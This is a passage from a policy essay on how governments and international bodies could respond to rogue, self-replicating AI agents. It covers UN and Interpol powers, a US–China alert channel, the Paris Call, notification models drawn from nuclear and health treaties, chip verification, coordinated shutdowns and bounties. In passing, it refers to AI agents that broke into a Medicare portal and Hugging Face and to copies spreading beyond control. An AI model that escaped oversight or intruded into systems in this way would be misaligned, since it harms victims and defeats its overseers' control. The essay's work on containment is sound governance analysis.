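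The Security Council has much greater legal power. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can order states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which could plausibly include a hosting company's internet connection. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. The Council can act fairly quickly when those five agree, as it did when it ordered every state to freeze terrorists' money 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. In 2020, however, a dispute between the United States and China delayed its first resolution on COVID-19 until July, more than three months after the World Health Organization (WHO) had called the outbreak a pandemic. Most leading AI developers are in those two countries, so a serious incident could well involve one of the two countries and give it a reason to block a resolution.

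The UN's newer AI bodies have no emergency role. Its scientific panel assesses evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together for discussion. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Shared evidence could help settle arguments after an incident, but the panel would need weeks to study what happened.

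The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news reports. The monitor can reveal patterns across countries, but it can't give early warning of an incident no journalist knows about. It couldn't have detected the Medicare break-in, for example, until the Australian prime minister announced it.

National AI institutes such as Britain's AISI have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members know how to test models, and some have agreements with leading developers, but China is not a member. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, has a narrower use because its members supervise the banks through which an agent might pay for servers. Its decisions aren't binding.

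The table gives estimates of what each body could do for the twelve countries. The estimates are based on the bodies' powers because none has faced such a case.

| Body | Main power | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpol | Share information | Send technical clues to national police | Connect investigators; circulate a notice for a suspect | Support arrests by national police |
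| Europol | Share information and convene | Call together cybercrime officers | Help plan a joint takedown | Analyse seized servers; plan another round |
| UN Security Council | Bind all states | Hold an emergency meeting | Order action, if nobody vetoes it | Impose sanctions on the state that refuses |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Advise and convene | Very little | Answer governments' scientific questions informally | Begin a review of the evidence |
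| OECD monitor | Share public information | Very little | Group press reports that may be related | Compare the incident with earlier ones |
| Network of AI institutes | Share expertise and recommend | Help identify the model | Test countermeasures on a contained copy | Advise on checks before reconnection |
| Financial Stability Board | Convene and recommend | Alert central banks | Coordinate warnings about suspicious payments | Recommend new checks on accounts |

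On the first day, the police networks and the institutes would be the most useful, along with the security teams at hosting companies, who often know one another already. At the growth rate assumed earlier, 50 per cent a week, a body that took four weeks to agree on a response to 1,000 copies would then face about 5,000.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made the most direct agreement of 2026 on AI incidents. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week both governments had announced a channel. In their statements, the United States described it as a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term,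 super intelligence, and China referred to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Neither government has published enough detail to show whether the channel can work. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public statements do not specify who staffs it, which incidents count or what either side must do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face could easily cause that confusion if it broke into a Chinese ministry's systems from an American server.

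A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange routine messages every week might be more willing to talk in a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

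Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, though Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Even if the channel works well, it covers only two countries, so Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

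### The Paris Call and the UN framework

The Paris Call of 9 November has more members and a longer text. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. By 23 November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI industry leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the start, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

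Developers that signed promised to have mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That covers the kind of agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but not a downloaded model or a self-running copy. The signatories only acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that this risk needs attention.

The signatories also promised rapid alert systems, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with an international response. They recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. In the hospital case, Canada and Finland are on the Dutch list of signatories, but Brazil and Singapore are not. Brazil could remind Canada and Finland of what they signed, but the text gives Brazil no right to an answer and sets no deadline.

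France did not sign an earlier call for human control of AI, which Australia and others made on 21 September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Governments that broadly agree about the danger are therefore in different, overlapping groups.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged all governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would also include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and help for countries that can't afford to apply them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have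 to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The UN can involve more countries than the smaller groups can, including some that may one day host a rogue system's servers. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants small states to have a "kill switch" that cuts off their access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wants AI companies to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank. The switch would protect Barbados from a faulty model that its own banks and ministries were using, but it would not stop an agent attacking those banks from a server in Virginia. To stop such an attack, Barbados would need the American government or the developer to promise to shut the agent down on request.

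### Two older systems for raising the alarm

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force that October and now has about 130 parties.

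The WHO's emergency powers come from the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the country with the outbreak disagrees.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that has spread radioactive material abroad, or may do so, in amounts that could affect another country's safety | An event that may be an international emergency |
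| Duty | Notify affected states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and send information that helps them limit the harm | Notify the WHO and answer its questions |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 48 hours to assess the event, then 24 hours to notify; 24 hours for a first reply to the WHO |
| Who can declare an emergency | Each government for itself | The WHO's director-general |
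| Sanction for silence | None | None |

Health officials notify the WHO of an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

The nuclear convention has a mixed record. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to harm people there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia, a party to the convention, denied that the plant was the source, and no government ever reported an accident. The convention has no inspectors who could have settled the question. Parties can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but many have opted out of that clause.

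Alerts can also go wrong when officials are trying to be open. In June 2008 a Slovenian reactor had an internal leak, but nothing harmful escaped the plant. Slovenia alerted the rest of Europe through a separate EU system, but it first notified some neighbours using a form meant for exercises.

The WHO has declared some emergencies late and others fairly early. It reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. With COVID-19, the WHO picked up reports from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the rules allow. On 23 January the WHO's expert committee was split on whether to declare an emergency. The WHO declared one a week later, when 18 countries besides China had confirmed cases.

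Governments don't have to follow the WHO's recommendations after a declaration, and many closed their borders in 2020 against its advice. Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that saw this might take longer to report the next time. Governments can also leave the WHO, as the United States did in January 2026.

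### What would work for AI

The most useful part of the nuclear convention is the duty to tell the affected country directly. This duty covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities, and each party must name a contact point. The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU impose no such duty towards a foreign victim.

A similar AI treaty would need to require the developer to tell its own government, and that government to tell the victim's. Governments license and inspect reactors, but the US government may know nothing about an agent in a company's training run. With a 24-hour limit on each step, Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in by about 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI wrote. The treaty would also need a lower threshold for notification than the nuclear one, because an intrusion that exposed only aggregate statistics hardly threatens a country's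 safety.

A government would struggle to keep a nuclear accident secret because radiation drifts across borders and other countries can measure it. An AI agent's requests are harder to spot because they look much like ordinary web traffic, though Transluce picked out some careless agents in public logs.

For that reason, the WHO's power to act on unofficial reports is probably a more useful model for AI than its power to declare an emergency. A web host, a victim or a research group could send evidence to an international office. The office would ask the government concerned for an explanation within 24 hours and could warn other countries if none came. In the German wiki case, a volunteer moderator would have had somewhere to report the problem.

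The 48 hours the WHO allows for assessment would be too long for AI copies that spread as fast as those in the Palisade test. Governments would have to send a first warning before assessing the incident and provide details later. An AI treaty should also protect countries that report honestly. Governments could agree, for example, not to block a country's entire cloud industry because it had reported one escaped agent.

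### A response body

Most proposals for an emergency body would build on existing institutions. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests placing rapid-response teams in the network of AI institutes, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. The teams would diagnose the threat, advise governments and help coordinate their actions. Chatham House thinks expanding the network is the best way to start, though a new international organisation may be feasible later.

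Allied teams could be ready sooner than a global body and could share secrets more easily. But a government outside the alliance may not let them in, and a rogue system is most likely to last in such a country. The IAEA partly solves this problem for nuclear accidents by having countries register experts and equipment in advance and letting a country that needs help choose which to accept. A government that would refuse an American team might accept one from Singapore or Kenya.

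Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* argues for basing the response in the UN. It proposes a global coordinator who could convene governments, technical experts and police at short notice, national contact points that operate around the clock, and backup communications such as radio. Backup communications would guard against the problem that slowed Rogers' repairs in 2022. With a single coordinator, Brazil would not have to call eleven governments separately. The article argues that emergency measures would have more legitimacy coming from the UN because every country has a seat there. But a UN coordinator without powers of its own would still have to wait for each government to agree.

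The two plans could be combined, with the UN office receiving warnings from any country and the institutes supplying the engineers. The Future Society stresses that "reporting is not response", and points out that the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A global coordinator could do little with a government that didn't know which of its agencies should respond.

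Governments can also write legal texts before they need them. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduced the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had prepared a draft years before other countries were ready to agree, so the final negotiation could move faster. A dormant AI treaty would set the main duties in advance and leave separate parts for governments to adapt to the crisis. Drafting one takes few resources, but a text written before the first real case may regulate the wrong thing, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with its exemption for tests.

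### A treaty that others can check

A country that promises to control its AI systems might cheat, or might not know what is running in its data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine how other governments could check whether it is complying. They had agreements between rivals such as the United States and China in mind.

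The simplest way for international institutions to track chips is to send inspectors who count them in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Countries could start this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. A more advanced method would have each chip prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

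Knowing where the chips are would help in a hunt for rogue copies, but some of the other methods are less relevant. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of 128 chips. This would stop the group from joining a large training run, but a rogue agent is already trained and could still run on the chips, because the limit leaves enough capacity to send and receive text.

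To control copies, inspectors would have to monitor the models running in data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult and suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that site. This might work for closed models, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which have worked for other treaties and need no new technology. When they were writing in late 2024, most of their technical methods still needed years of research, but they thought greater physical access could often substitute for that research. The main obstacle is therefore political, because few governments would welcome foreign inspectors in the data centres that train their best models.

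### Switching off at the same time

Chatham House proposes that companies and governments agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger synchronised responses, such as model shutdowns. Gruetzemacher includes shutdowns across several jurisdictions among the harshest responses to accidents.

A government may hesitate to go first, because a shutdown costs it money and may achieve little if other countries don't follow. Suppose disconnecting the suspect servers costs a country $20 million. This prevents $100 million in damage to that country, but only if enough others also disconnect theirs. Acting makes financial sense if the government thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that they will. If the shutdown costs $60 million, the government must think the chance is more than 60 per cent.

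Conditional orders would reduce this risk. Each government would prepare a shutdown order and confirm that it was ready, and all the orders would take effect together once enough countries had confirmed. No government would then carry out a shutdown that failed because too few others took part. The agreement shouldn't require every country to confirm, since any one of them could then block the shutdown. A better threshold might be confirmation from countries that together host 90 per cent of the known copies.

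In the example, suppose each of the twelve countries has 100 copies and eleven of them shut theirs down together. The 100 copies in the twelfth country survive. If nobody removed any more copies and their number grew by half each week, there would be 1,200 again in just over six weeks. A joint shutdown would give governments about six weeks to secure other machines and put pressure on the one that had refused.

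When asked to disconnect servers, each government should issue its own order through people who can verify the request by a separate route. The order should expire after a few days unless someone renews it. No single switch should be able to disconnect servers worldwide, because a hacker or the rogue system itself could try to use it.

### When a government refuses

Governments may refuse to act for different reasons. One may have no staff who can find the server, another may distrust the evidence, and a third may be using the agent against a rival. If a government lacks staff, other countries should help. They could send engineers, pay for the host's losses and let local police make the seizure. A government that distrusts the evidence could examine the logs itself or ask an institute in a neutral country to check them. These offers cost little compared with sanctions and could be made on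 the first day.

Sanctions are slower and easier to evade. The Security Council could impose them on a state, but a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself or an ally. Individual countries can also sanction hosting companies. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host that it accused of serving ransomware gangs. According to the US Treasury, Aeza then moved some of its infrastructure to a British front company. The Treasury sanctioned that company in November, four months after the first sanctions, but the number of copies of an AI system could recover in six weeks.

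Cutting off the host's internet connection can work much faster. In November 2008 two carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled large spam networks. The carriers did not need a court order. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight, although it recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts. A host in a safe haven could be disconnected in the same way, but less easily if a state-owned carrier supplied its connection.

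Governments could also deny the country advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends tracking chips to keep them away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which gives the United States and its allies considerable leverage. Denial would limit how many new copies of the AI system the country could support, but the chips already there would keep working for years. It would also make it harder to ask for China's help, since chip controls are among the main disputes between China and the United States.

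Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens them, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the major powers. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so the threat of sabotage should discourage reckless projects as well as bids for dominance. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states warn clearly about what would provoke an attack, be more open about their data centres, and build them far from cities.

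Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may be unable to see how far a rival's project has progressed. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point to unclear red lines and doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a government watching a rival's data centre may not know whether it holds a dangerous model or an ordinary one, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

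The argument is even weaker for self-running copies. Sabotage might stop a system confined to one data centre in a country that refused to act. Once the copies had spread to twelve countries, destroying one building would leave most of them running. The threat of sabotage would also discourage the honest reporting that an alert system needs, because a government that admitted losing control of an AI system might invite an attack on its own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that governments will think about sabotage in an emergency, which is a good reason to have working communication channels and agreed limits before one begins.

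### Who could run an international bounty?

The US State Department has the money and experience to run rewards, but its programmes cover people, not AI systems, and an American offer may have little effect in countries that distrust the United States. Interpol has better connections with police but no fund for rewards. International courts have also lacked such a fund. When the UN tribunal for Rwanda was looking for Félicien Kabuga, accused of financing the 1994 genocide, the United States offered up to $5 million for information. The tribunal had indicted him in 1997, and French police found him near Paris in 2020, mainly by tracing his relatives' phones.

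The funds that pay for damage from oil tankers offer a better model. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute, and an office in London handles claims from victims in the member states. An AI fund could charge companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Ten companies paying $2 million each would provide $20 million a year, enough for a few large rewards. A treaty would have to make the charge compulsory. Developers who had done nothing wrong would also have to pay, as careful oil importers do.

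The fund should leave judging evidence and investigating to other bodies. National AI institutes could check the technical claims, and Interpol's contacts could pass good tips to the police in the right country. A small panel could then decide on payment under published rules, including one reward per system and no reward for anyone who breaks into computers. No company should sit on the panel when its own model is involved, because it might prefer that no reward be paid.

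Informants might be able to accept money from a neutral international fund without committing treason, which would be a clear advantage over an American reward. Their own governments could still outlaw the payments, however. The fund also couldn't resettle anyone itself, so it would need at least one member country to agree in advance to take in informants and their families.
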